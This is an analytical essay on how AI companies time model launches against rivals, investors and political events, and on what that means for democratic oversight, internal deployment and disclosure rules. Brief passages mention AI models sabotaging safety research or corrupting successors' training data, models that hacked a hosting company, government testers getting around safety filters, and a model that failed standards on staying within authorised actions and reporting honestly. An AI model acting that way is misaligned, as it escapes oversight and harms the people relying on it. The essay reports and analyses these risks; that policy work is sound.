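To show that companies time launches against rivals, a researcher would need to find more launches close together than chance would produce, or a witness who says a company moved a date because of a competitor. Showing that companies time launches for investors would take the same kind of evidence about funding rounds and share sales. It is much harder to show that a company timed a launch to influence the debate about AI risk, because a launch timed to compete with Google will also fall near some hearing or vote. A researcher would need a document or witness that gives the motive, or a pattern of launches around political dates that competition can't explain.

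### How OpenAI chose ChatGPT's date

In mid-November 2022, an OpenAI executive told staff to release a chatbot within two weeks. The order confused some of them because they had spent the year working on GPT-4, which the company planned to release in early 2023 along with a few chatbots. According to a *New York Times* article that Khaleej Times reprinted, some executives feared that rivals would upstage them by releasing chatbots before GPT-4 was out. They also thought that releasing a chatbot based on an older model would bring useful feedback. ChatGPT came out 13 days after the order.

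In Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), four people said that Altman had heard Anthropic was working on a chatbot and immediately directed employees to rush out a competing product. The longer version of the report in Inside Retail adds that OpenAI had at one point considered launching its chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023.

Other accounts give different reasons for ChatGPT's release. Willison (2025), a programmer's blog, quotes a *Forbes* article reporting that OpenAI had shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 in favour of more specialised tools. The company changed course in November, when those tools had failed to catch on internally and image generators such as Stable Diffusion were attracting many users. OODA Loop reports that Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, recalled an executive meeting devoted to whether to release ChatGPT at all, in which Altman favoured "just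 trying it".

These accounts are compatible, and the two that explain the hurry, both based on anonymous sources, attribute it to fear of a rival's chatbot. The *New York Times* spoke to its sources about two months after the launch, while Reuters published three and a half years later, in an article about the feud between the two companies. By then, the Reuters sources may have been inclined to give the feud a larger role. The *Times* article mentions rivals in general, so the fear of being upstaged is better established than Anthropic's role.

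In none of the accounts did anyone choose 30 November for its effect on voters or legislators. Some employees thought a chatbot built on a two-year-old model might seem boring, and Meta's chatbot had flopped a few months earlier. Former board member Tasha McCauley testified that OpenAI didn't tell its board about the launch decision, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches*. People who doubt that a product will succeed are unlikely to be using it to sway world opinion, which counts against the view that ChatGPT's launch was an engineered spectacle.

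If OpenAI had waited until March 2023 to launch its chat assistant with GPT-4, the public would have gotten access to a fluent chatbot about three and a half months later than it did. The delay would have been shorter if Anthropic had launched one first.

### Launches aimed at a rival's big day

GPT-4o is the best-known case of a launch timed against a rival. OpenAI's *Spring Update* (2024) is dated 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference, I/O, opened. Business Insider's *Looks like Google tried to one-up OpenAI* (2024) reports that, about 30 minutes before OpenAI's livestream, Google posted a video of its own voice assistant recognising what a phone's camera was pointed at. *Google I/O shows why the search giant is sitting pretty against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) calls OpenAI's launch "preemptive".

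Complaints filed in November 2025 allege that Sam Altman learned of Google's plans for 14 May and ordered GPT-4o released a day earlier, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. The Tech Justice Law Project, which helped bring the cases, says OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into a week to beat Google. Florida's lawsuit makes the same allegation and adds that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*.

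These allegations come from people who want to show that OpenAI was reckless, but part of the story has independent support. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* summarises a *Washington Post* investigation in which three sources described pressure to finish the tests in time for a May launch date that the company's leaders had set. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. The investigation doesn't establish that Google's conference determined the date, but nobody has offered a better explanation for the choice of that Monday.

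OpenAI has denied timing a later release against Google. In early December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3 Pro, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff that a model which beat Gemini 3 in internal tests would follow the next week, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, told reporters that the code red had helped, "but that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, notes that customers had been testing the model for several weeks, so it must have existed before the code red.

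Simo's answer rebuts the idea that OpenAI built the model in a week to respond to Google, but OpenAI may still have chosen that week to release it because of Google. A company with a nearly finished model can release it now or spend another month improving it, and in his memo, Altman gave the release date alongside a comparison with Gemini 3. Rivalry probably changes launch dates by days or weeks much more often than by years.

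### Why crowded weeks prove little

OpenAI and Google appeared to compete for attention in December 2024. OpenAI held "12 Days of Shipmas", with a release or demonstration on each of 12 consecutive working days. OpenAI's *Advanced Voice Mode gets video* (2024) lists the highlights of the first seven, including a finished version of the reasoning model o1, a more expensive subscription and the video generator Sora. During this run, Google presented Gemini 2.0, its first AI agents and a system for smart glasses. BGR's *Will ChatGPT steal Google’s thunder again ahead of I/O 2025?* (2025) notes that customers still couldn't get the agents or the glasses system almost six months later, which suggests that Google announced them early to get attention.

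The matching dates don't strengthen that argument. When one company announces something every working day for two and a half weeks, anything a rival announces in that time will fall on the same day as one of those announcements.

Conference schedules explain much of the rush of AI news in May 2025. Within one week, Google made about 100 announcements at I/O, including a video model whose clips many people couldn't tell from real footage. Anthropic presented its Claude 4 models at its own conference, and OpenAI bought a hardware company founded by the designer Jony Ive. Axios' *AI race goes supersonic in milestone-packed week* (2025) describes the week as partly a competition to steal headlines. But companies book conference halls months ahead, and Tech Brew's *Tech giants one-up each other in a weeklong AI news blitz* attributes the rush to the season for developer conferences. BGR had wondered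 whether OpenAI would again launch something big for consumers on the eve of I/O. It didn't, although the Ive deal became public during the conference.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day, 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) and Epoch AI's database entry *Claude Opus 4.6* confirm the date. The Oxford e-Research Centre (2026) says the releases came "within minutes of each other", and press reports put the gap at 27 minutes. Both companies presented their models as useful for more than writing software, although OpenAI offered its model only to paying ChatGPT subscribers.

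### How many coincidences should chance produce?

Suppose two companies each make 20 launches a year, on days picked at random from 250 working days. There are 20 × 20 = 400 possible pairs of launches, one from each company, and each pair has a 1 in 250 chance of sharing a day. The expected number of same-day pairs is 400 / 250 = 1.6 a year.

Two companies that know nothing of each other's plans have about an 80% chance of launching on the same day at least once in a year, if each launches on 20 of 250 possible days. Each launch by the second company has a probability of 230 / 250, or 0.92, of missing all 20 of the first company's days. The probability that all 20 launches miss is about 0.92²⁰, or 0.19.

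Real companies don't choose days at random, even when they ignore each other. If both prefer the middle of the week, they share fewer possible days and will collide more often:

| | Any working day | Tuesday to Thursday only |
|---|---|---|
| Same-day pairs expected in a year | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Chance of at least one | about 80% | about 95% |
| Chance of three or more | 21% | about 50% |
| Chance of five or more | 1% | 10% |

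OpenAI and Anthropic launched products on the same day at least three times in 2026, on 5 February, 22 September and 7 October. Nolan (2026) reports in *What AI slowdown?* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna appeared within hours of each other on 22 September. On 7 October, OpenAI brought GPT-6 to ChatGPT and Anthropic released its small model Haiku 5.5, according to 吕 (2026) in *一个抢入口一个拼低价，两大模型厂商同日上新*. All three dates fell between Tuesday and Thursday. Under those assumptions, three shared dates are not surprising, and companies that launch more than 20 products a year should expect more.

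The 27-minute gap is also less remarkable than it sounds. If two companies launch on the same day and each picks a time at random within an eight-hour working day, the launches would fall within 27 minutes of each other about 11% of the time. If both pick a time at random within the same hour of the morning, the figure would be about 70%.

Launches that nearly coincide are even more common. Someone who also counts launches one working day apart has about a 99% chance of finding at least one pair a year. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) noted that it came just one week after Anthropic's latest model. At 20 launches a year, OpenAI would release something within a week of any given Anthropic launch about a third of the time.

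The GPT-4o launch is better evidence of strategic timing than any of these pairs because Google had announced the date of I/O well beforehand, so OpenAI could have chosen its own date with I/O in mind. If all 20 of a company's launches in a year count, the chance that one falls on the eve of I/O by coincidence is about 8%. If only its two biggest events count, the chance is below 1%. The right figure depends on what an observer would have found suspicious before seeing the date, which nobody recorded.

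Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the AI benchmarking company Arena, told Reuters that whenever Anthropic or OpenAI releases something, the bet is that the other will soon follow. A researcher could test this by listing every launch by both companies over several years, with rules fixed in advance about what counts. She would then shift all of OpenAI's dates forwards or backwards by the same random number of weeks, count the pairs of launches by the two companies that fall close together, and repeat this thousands of times. The shifts keep each company's usual weekdays and spacing between launches but remove any reaction to the other company. If the real calendar had more close pairs than 95% of the shifted ones, that would be evidence that at least one company times its launches around the other's. If one company launched more often just after its rival than just before, that would suggest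 it was the one reacting.

Nobody seems to have published such a test, so the evidence that companies sometimes time launches against rivals comes from people who described the decisions. That evidence is good for ChatGPT and fairly good for GPT-4o.

### Investors and the season

Shipmas was openly a holiday campaign, so OpenAI does consider the calendar. Companies may also time launches with investors in mind. *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times on 19 September 2026, cited three sources who said Anthropic was thinking of releasing a new model before first selling shares to the public, to counter the success of GPT-6 Astra. Astra had about 13% of the business spending on AI tracked by the expenses company Ramp, and Anthropic's Claude Fable had about 8%. Some potential investors were wondering whether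 Anthropic was still ahead. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three days after the report was published.

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 at an awkward time, ten days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for companies to improve their models more slowly. Anthropic acknowledged the order of events. Nolan describes Opus 5.5 as a cheaper model that was not a major step up in capability, which made the release easier to reconcile with Amodei's appeal.

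The report is good evidence that Anthropic discussed investors when considering launch dates, but it doesn't show that concerns about investors determined this date. Its sources said the deliberations also included safety tests. The report doesn't name the model. The influence of investors can't be separated from that of competition in this case, because the investors were worried about the rival.

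OpenAI raises money so often that a launch's closeness to a funding event is not, on its own, evidence of strategic timing. *你放假，AI在进化* (梁, 2026) describes a single week in which OpenAI held its developer conference on 29 September, the Japanese investor SoftBank paid in another $10 billion on 1 October, and the press reported talks about at least $30 billion more. Almost any launch that year would have fallen close to a funding event.

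The same conference also provides the best evidence that showmanship does not always win. Just before it, OpenAI put its next flagship, GPT-6.1 Astra, on hold, having planned to release it in ChatGPT in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, explained that the model had not met the company's standard for staying within what users had authorised and for reporting honestly what it had done. This decision to delay a 2026 release because of tests contrasts with 2024, when, by the *Washington Post*'s account, OpenAI made the tests fit the launch date. Commercial caution may also have contributed, since 梁 cites bank analysts who thought the delay shrewd for a company with so many large clients.

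### OpenAI says it releases products so that society can adapt

AI companies face two opposite accusations about using launches to influence opinion about AI risk. One is that they launch products to make people take AI seriously. The other is that they do it to calm people down or distract them from the risks.

OpenAI openly subscribes to something like the first. Under its policy of iterative deployment, a term it used when announcing ChatGPT in November 2022, it releases successive models to the public so that society can adapt step by step. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), an OpenAI essay, argues that if a company develops powerful AI in secret and releases it all at once, nobody will be ready for it. If the company releases weaker systems along the way, people and institutions can see the benefits and harms for themselves, the economy can adjust, and governments have time to write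 rules. The company also learns from how people misuse its products, which it can't fully predict in the laboratory.

Altman applied this reasoning to ChatGPT in a 2023 interview with *The Atlantic*. He said that OpenAI could have kept working in its own building for five more years and produced something astonishing, but that the public couldn't have prepared for the shock. On this account, releasing ChatGPT gave the public and governments warning.

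OpenAI's policy of gradual release may well be a sincere reason for releasing models at all, but it explains very little about dates. A chatbot released in March 2023 would have fit the policy just as well as one released in November 2022, and the people who described the hurry that November spoke about rivals. Critics also object that the policy is too convenient for the company, because it turns every commercial release into a public service. The objection has some force, but a convenient motive can still be sincere. A better test is what OpenAI does when gradual release and commercial interest conflict. It put gradual release first when it postponed GPT-6.1 Astra, but put commercial interest first when it squeezed the tests of GPT-4o.

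Altman's conduct after ChatGPT's launch fits less well with the policy of releasing products to make governments pay attention. Two people told the *New York Times* that he was worried that too much hype could provoke a regulatory backlash. When Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, tweeted that ChatGPT had reached two million users, Altman asked him to delete the tweet. He may have wanted lawmakers to be informed rather than alarmed, and he flew to Washington that winter to explain the product's strengths and weaknesses. This is the closest recorded case of an AI company's leader trying to dampen the political reaction to a launch, though it concerned publicity rather than the launch date.

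No public document or testimony shows that a company chose a launch date to reduce concern about AI risk. People seldom write down a motive like that, so the lack of evidence doesn't prove much. But former employees and board members of OpenAI have talked at length to reporters and in court about why the company hurried, and they attribute the hurry to competition.

### Anthropic's delay and the quarrel over "Decoding Intentions"

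Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, but held it back from the public and used it for safety research. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company said it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities and tried to be careful about demonstrating them. It began offering Claude once the gap between Claude and publicly available AI had narrowed. The public launch was on 14 March 2023, the same day as GPT-4's.

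Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot is the clearest case of a company choosing when to launch because of the risks of AI. It was concerned less about public opinion than about other companies, since an impressive product might set off a race in which everybody cut corners. If Reuters's sources are right, the restraint failed, because even a rumour of the chatbot was enough to make OpenAI hurry.

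*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), considered how outsiders can tell whether a government or company means what it says about AI. It drew on the theory of costly signals. Anyone can promise to be careful, so a promise is weaker evidence of sincerity than an action that would disadvantage somebody who didn't mean it. The paper used Anthropic's delay as an example. By waiting until a rival had released a comparable product, Anthropic gave up the chance to be first, and the paper took this as a sign that its commitment to safety was real. The paper was more critical of ChatGPT's release, which it linked to frantic corner-cutting elsewhere in the industry.

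Toner was then on OpenAI's board. According to the *New York Times*, Altman told colleagues that he had criticised her for the paper, which he considered damaging while the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection agency, was investigating OpenAI. Toner defended it as academic analysis. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had lacked candour, and he returned within days. Toner then left the board.

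The quarrel shows that OpenAI's chief executive cared how regulators would interpret the story of ChatGPT's launch, but not that he had considered them when he set the date a year earlier. The paper's inference also has a weakness, because a delay is a costly signal only if the company could have launched and would have gained by doing so. Anthropic was a small company in 2022, with limited computing power and no consumer business, so it may have given up less by waiting than it seems in hindsight. ChatGPT's success shows what Anthropic lost, but hardly anyone, including OpenAI, expected that success.

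### Elections, hearings and votes

Companies have held products back with an election in mind. OpenAI showed its first Sora videos in February 2024. The following month, Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, told the *Wall Street Journal* that misinformation was a consideration and that the company would not release anything if it was unsure how it might affect elections. OpenAI released Sora to the public on 9 December 2024, five weeks after the US presidential election. It also held back a tool that could copy a person's voice from a 15-second recording, and mentioned the election year in explaining why.

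Waiting to release Sora made it less likely that someone would use it to deceive voters and that OpenAI would be blamed. Either motive would lead to the same date. Sora also needed a lot of computing power, so it might not have been ready sooner anyway. AI companies don't always wait until after elections. GPT-6, for example, reached ChatGPT less than four weeks before the 2026 midterms. A government can also influence a launch date by asking a company to wait, but that isn't the company's own strategy.

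If companies timed launches to influence lawmakers, launches should cluster around hearings and votes. At first sight they do:

| Launch | Political event nearby | Timing of the event |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | EU governments adopt their position on the AI Act | 6 days later |
| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | Two congressional hearings on AI | 6 days earlier |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | A group of US senators publishes a plan for AI policy | 2 days later |
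| DeepSeek R1, 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Joe Biden's executive order on AI | Same day |
| ChatGPT's image generator, 25 March 2025 | Virginia's governor vetoes an AI bill | 1 day earlier |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models take effect | 5 days earlier |
| Sora app, 30 September 2025 | California's governor signs a law on frontier AI | 1 day earlier |
| GPT-6, 7 October 2026 | US midterm elections | 27 days later |

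Seven of the eight launches fell within a week of a political event, but chance alone could produce that many matches. OpenAI almost certainly did not plan its image generator around a veto in Virginia, and the other matches came from the same kind of search. If a year had only 25 notable political events about AI, scattered at random, about two thirds of all launches would fall within five working days of one. Since 2023 there have been many more than 25 a year, so a search through parliaments, governors and agencies on two continents will find a match for nearly every launch.

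A fair test would choose a short list of political events before looking at launch dates. Hearings at which a company's own executives testify would be a good choice, since the company knows those dates in advance and has a lot at stake. OpenAI released ChatGPT's iPhone app two days after Altman's Senate testimony in May 2023, but this is weak evidence of strategic timing because nobody has counted how many other hearings had no launch near them.

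### How researchers detect strategic timing elsewhere

Companies and governments in other fields seem to time their news. The best-known example is companies releasing bad results on Fridays, when investors are thinking about the weekend. *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements* (DellaVigna and Pollet, 2009) compared share price reactions to earnings news on different weekdays. On Fridays, the immediate reaction was 15% weaker, the delayed reaction was 70% stronger, and trading volume was 8% lower. Investors seemed to overlook the news at first and react to it later.

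If investors pay less attention on Fridays, a company with poor results can delay their reaction for a few days by announcing then. But Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko (2016), in *Are Friday Announcements Special?*, found that companies that announce on Fridays also get a weak reaction when they announce on other weekdays. At least part of the apparent Friday effect therefore comes from differences between these companies and others. Comparisons of AI companies that launch on different days have the same problem.

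Research on governments has a cleverer design. *Media Attention and Strategic Timing in Politics* (Djourelova and Durante, 2022) examined about four decades of executive orders by American presidents. Presidents were more likely to sign orders on the eve of days when other big stories dominated the news. This held only when the opposing party controlled Congress and was likely to object, and mainly for orders apt to attract bad publicity. The pattern also appeared only with news the White House could have foreseen, such as a major sporting event, and not with surprises such as an earthquake, which is the strongest evidence that the timing was intentional.

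Durante and Zhuravskaya (2018) used similar reasoning in *Attack When the World Is Not Watching?* Between 2000 and 2011, Israeli military operations against Palestinians were more likely the day before predictable events were due to dominate the American news. Palestinian attacks showed no such pattern.

This research predicts that AI companies would time launches and bad news differently. To get attention for a launch, a company would avoid days when an election or the Olympics will fill the news. Reports of an accident, a failed safety test or the departure of a senior safety researcher would appear more often on Fridays and on the eve of big events, when they would get less attention. None of the eight launches in the table fell on a Friday, which is consistent with the prediction, but if launches were spread randomly across weekdays, there would still be about a 17% chance that none of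 the eight fell on a Friday.

To run the test properly, researchers would collect every launch and every unwelcome disclosure by the leading companies since 2022. They would measure how crowded the news was each day, for instance by the minutes television bulletins gave their top stories, and separate scheduled events from surprises. Launches for software developers would serve as a comparison, since companies have less reason to time them for the general public. If unwelcome disclosures clustered before big scheduled events but not before surprises, the pattern would be hard to explain as competition between companies.

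The number of disclosures limits what such a study could find. Out of 100 weekday disclosures, about 20 should fall on a Friday by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a preference for Fridays, the true share released on that day would have to be about 31%. A company that hid bad news only occasionally would probably go undetected. Attention to ChatGPT lasted for months and came in repeated bursts, so the choice of day may matter less for a big launch than for a document that reporters either notice that week or never read.

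## What do launches mean for democratic oversight?

A launch can affect politics even if the company chose the date only to beat a rival. The concern about democracy rests on a short argument:

1. The public learns about AI mainly from what companies release.
2. Companies decide what to release and when.
3. Companies therefore influence when the public pays attention to AI, and which parts of it people think about.

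Political scientists call this kind of influence agenda-setting. In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw (1972) asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, about the key issues of the 1968 presidential campaign. The voters' answers closely matched the issues news outlets had covered most. The outlets may have been following their audience, but later experiments with edited television news found that coverage changes which problems viewers consider important.

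If the argument about AI is right, voters mostly examine the parts of the technology that companies have decided to show them.

### Do companies set the agenda?

The first premise was more accurate in 2023 than it is in 2026. Coverage of AI on popular news sites rose sixfold after ChatGPT's launch, but people have since learned much about AI in other ways. In July 2026, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that this and similar breaches led some technology and government leaders to renew their calls for curbs on AI. Reporters also revealed that OpenAI had rushed its tests of GPT-4o, and many towns discussed AI because of a data centre.

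Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of the filters that block dangerous requests, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026). The testers found several ways around the filters, and the companies used the results to strengthen them.

These other sources have limits. Reporters need someone inside the company to talk, people learn from incidents only after something has gone wrong, and government testers see only what a company shows them.

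A company can also draw attention to a model without releasing it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos, which the general public couldn't yet use, had made a leap in hacking ability. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces a presidential order on AI in June to that announcement. A more accurate version of the first premise is that the public learns about AI largely from what companies reveal, including about models they haven't released.

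The second premise has also become less true, because the American government now has a say in when models are released. OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June 2026 but limited it to a small group at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, cites a report that the administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. Company executives and officials settled the matter between them, so the government's involvement doesn't give the public more influence over release dates.

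The conclusion holds if "influence" means only that companies can make people think about a product. There is little evidence that they can decide what people conclude. Concern about AI in Pew's surveys stayed within two points through five large launches. Companies also compete for attention, so none of them sets the agenda alone.

### The case for judging AI by what companies release

In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), the philosopher John Dewey made a good argument for letting ordinary people judge complicated things. He observed that the person who wears a shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. Teachers found out within weeks what ChatGPT did to homework, sooner than a government committee would have. OpenAI's own testers could hardly have discovered it in a laboratory.

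OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment rests on a similar idea. Sam Altman has argued that developing AI in secret would be worse than releasing it publicly. That argument serves OpenAI's interests, but it has some support, since the European Parliament wrote much tougher rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT's launch.

But some harms of AI aren't apparent to the user. A woman who asks a chatbot about her medication may notice that the answer is wrong, but not that the same model would help a stranger attack a hospital's computers, or that the company is using it to train its successor. Trying a product can therefore teach people about its everyday faults without teaching them anything about catastrophic risk. It can even falsely reassure them, as may have happened to participants in the British experiment.

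The public may also get a different product from the one that worries experts. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. This is a sensible precaution, but it means ordinary users can't try the abilities that led OpenAI to place the model in its "critical" category for cybersecurity.

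### The case that launches distort oversight

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes a dilemma that fits AI launches well. While a technology is new, society can change it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and it is hard to change. The public gets its first good look at a model when it launches, which is also when millions of people start to rely on it.

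Public attention also fades. Anthony Downs argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) that public interest in a problem typically jumps after an alarming discovery, then declines as people realise what they would have to give up to solve it, or get bored. Dutch newspaper coverage of ChatGPT followed roughly this course in 2023. Laws take longer to pass than this attention lasts, so legislators may reach the difficult clauses when only lobbyists are still following the subject.

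People pay attention to the AI systems they can use. In December 2022 the public was trying ChatGPT, while OpenAI had built the stronger GPT-4 but had not yet released it. People who formed a view of AI that winter therefore based it on a system OpenAI had already surpassed.

The strongest reply is that without ChatGPT, the public would probably have paid less attention to AI rather than paid attention to better things. GPT-3 came out in 2020 as a tool for developers, and hardly anyone outside the field discussed how to regulate it. Downs himself thought that a burst of attention has lasting effects, because the agencies and programmes created during it usually survive. The European duties for general-purpose models are a good example.

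Both cases seem right, but about different harms. Launches inform people fairly well about problems that users encounter, such as cheating, bad advice and fake pictures, but poorly about risks that arise before a release or without one. How much this matters depends on what companies do with models that the public can't use.

### Models that work inside the company

Internal deployment is a company's use of its own models before, or without, releasing them to the public. AI companies use these models to write software, run experiments and produce training data for the next model. Charnock and colleagues define it slightly differently, as the use of any model for sensitive work inside the company, even if the public can use that model too. They reason that a model with access to the company's training systems poses a risk there whether or not customers also have it.

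Such a model could sabotage safety research, put hidden flaws into code or corrupt its successors' training data if its training had given it harmful aims or an outsider had tampered with it. People inside the company could also misuse it, and a consumer launch does not reveal any of these risks to the public.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) concluded that there appeared to be no rules for the internal deployment of highly advanced systems. It also found that "deploy" could cover internal use in most of the legal texts it examined, so regulators may already have more authority than they exercise. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still found that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on releases.

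A delay between internal use and release matters more when progress is fast. Suppose that some measure of ability, such as the length of the tasks a model can finish, doubles at a steady rate:

lead of the internal model = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

Suppose a company has each model internally for four months before releasing it, and capability by this measure doubles every four months. The internal model is then twice as capable as the public one. If the doubling time falls to one month and the delay stays the same, the internal model is 2⁴, or 16, times as capable. This is a weakness in iterative deployment, because a company can release models as regularly as ever while the public falls further behind.

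Charnock and colleagues propose that companies answer specific questions about their internal models, such as how long the models work without human guidance, what share of the changes to the training systems a human expert reviews, and how much of the company's computing power goes to internal models. Companies would report test results after each major internal update, or every 90 days if that came sooner.

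Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure has risks. A company that revealed a big shift of computing power to internal research might push its rivals to make the same shift, and a detailed description of safeguards would help people evade them. The researchers therefore suggest summaries for the public and details for regulators and trusted outsiders. This is reasonable, but public opinion would then depend on what those outsiders are allowed and willing to pass on.

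### The weaknesses in internet cryptography

In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI revealed that, while testing unreleased models in recent months, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the American government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They did not name any algorithm, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public.

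The public first heard of the discoveries from the government, three days earlier. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), three federal bodies announced on 2 December that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use, and said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. In its own notice the same day, the National Security Agency (NSA), one of the three, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The two notices may be compatible, since a threat can be significant without being immediate, but a reader without inside knowledge couldn't tell how worried to be.

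There are good reasons for the secrecy. Anyone who knew which algorithm was weak could start looking for the flaw, while banks and governments need months or years to replace the algorithm. Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) named the two algorithms its researchers had attacked and described the findings in detail. Those attacks didn't affect any system in use. The difference suggests Anthropic was weighing the danger of publication in each case, not simply hiding what its models can do.

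Still, nobody could have learned of this ability by using a product, and polls about chatbots could not have measured opinion on it. Because the companies won't give the dates, outsiders can't work out how long the public went uninformed.

Voters can reasonably have views on who must be told about such a discovery and how quickly, who decides what stays secret, and when the secrecy ends, though it would make little sense to ask them which algorithm to replace first. There is a precedent in how American agencies handle flaws they discover in common software. They have to decide whether to report each flaw for repair or keep it for spying. The individual decisions are secret, but in 2017 the White House published the rules for making them, including which agencies take part and what they must consider. Citizens can therefore judge the rules without knowing about any of the flaws. No comparable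 public rules cover what an AI company's unreleased model discovers.

### Rules that don't wait for a launch

Several governments now require or request information on a schedule that doesn't depend entirely on launches. The table covers five sets of rules and one emergency order.

| Measure | What it makes visible | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary framework | The model itself | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days before chosen partners get it |
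| US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | That the government objected | Anthropic, which told the public | After release |
| California's SB 53 | Safety policies and a report on each new model | The public | No later than release |
| | Summary of risks from internal use | A state office | About every three months |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety policies | The public | From January 2027 |
| | Serious safety incidents | The state | Within 72 hours |
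| Illinois's SB 315 | How developers are meeting their duties | Independent auditors | Yearly from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | That a model passes the computing threshold | The European Commission | Within two weeks of that becoming known |
| | Summary of training data | The public | At release |

In his order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump told agencies to design a voluntary process for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the NSA uses classified tests to help decide which models qualify. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to "other trusted partners". The order sets no minimum period, so one day would satisfy it. It also sets no interval before public release, although PPC Land and others describe the 30 days that way. A draft from May had allowed up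 to 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press.

The administration finished the framework by the start of August but has not published it. On 1 September, the non-profit Protect Democracy sued to have it released. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's complaint that the executive branch is choosing, without oversight from Congress or the public, which companies may release products and which customers get them early.

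The government replied on 30 October that it would release nothing. It had found 30 records totaling 60 pages, according to *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an account of the government's letter by the small news site Bot Mutiny. One record was the seven-page framework itself, and 28 were messages telling AI companies which partners could have early access to a model. The government cited national security and commercial confidentiality, among other grounds.

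National security is a good reason to keep the tests secret, since a developer who knew them could train a model to score just below the threshold, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold the procedure, the legal basis and the criteria for choosing partners. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the big companies have read the rules while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving the Republican Party early access to a model before an election and refusing it to the Democrats. Nobody has produced evidence that anything like this has happened, but outsiders could not rule it out under the present secrecy.

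Ten days after Trump signed the order, which disclaims any licensing requirement, the government forced two models off the market. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone to make sure it complied. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a way around Fable's safeguards, and argued that other public models could find the same minor software flaws.

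The government revoked the order on 30 June, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. The government had not published the text when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* appeared, so the public had only the company's account of the dispute. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the administration was punishing Anthropic after a quarrel over military uses of its models. The Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, acknowledges that the action may have been legitimate. Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, under a law with a transparent process. The episode shows that a state can intervene quickly and that voters may still have no way to judge whether it should have.

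California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does more than the federal framework to inform the public, but it requires a company to report on a new model only when the company releases it. For unreleased models, the law requires summaries of the risks from internal use, which California exempts from its public records law. Charnock and colleagues add that the law doesn't specify what information about internal use the summaries must include. A company could presumably comply with a few reassuring paragraphs.

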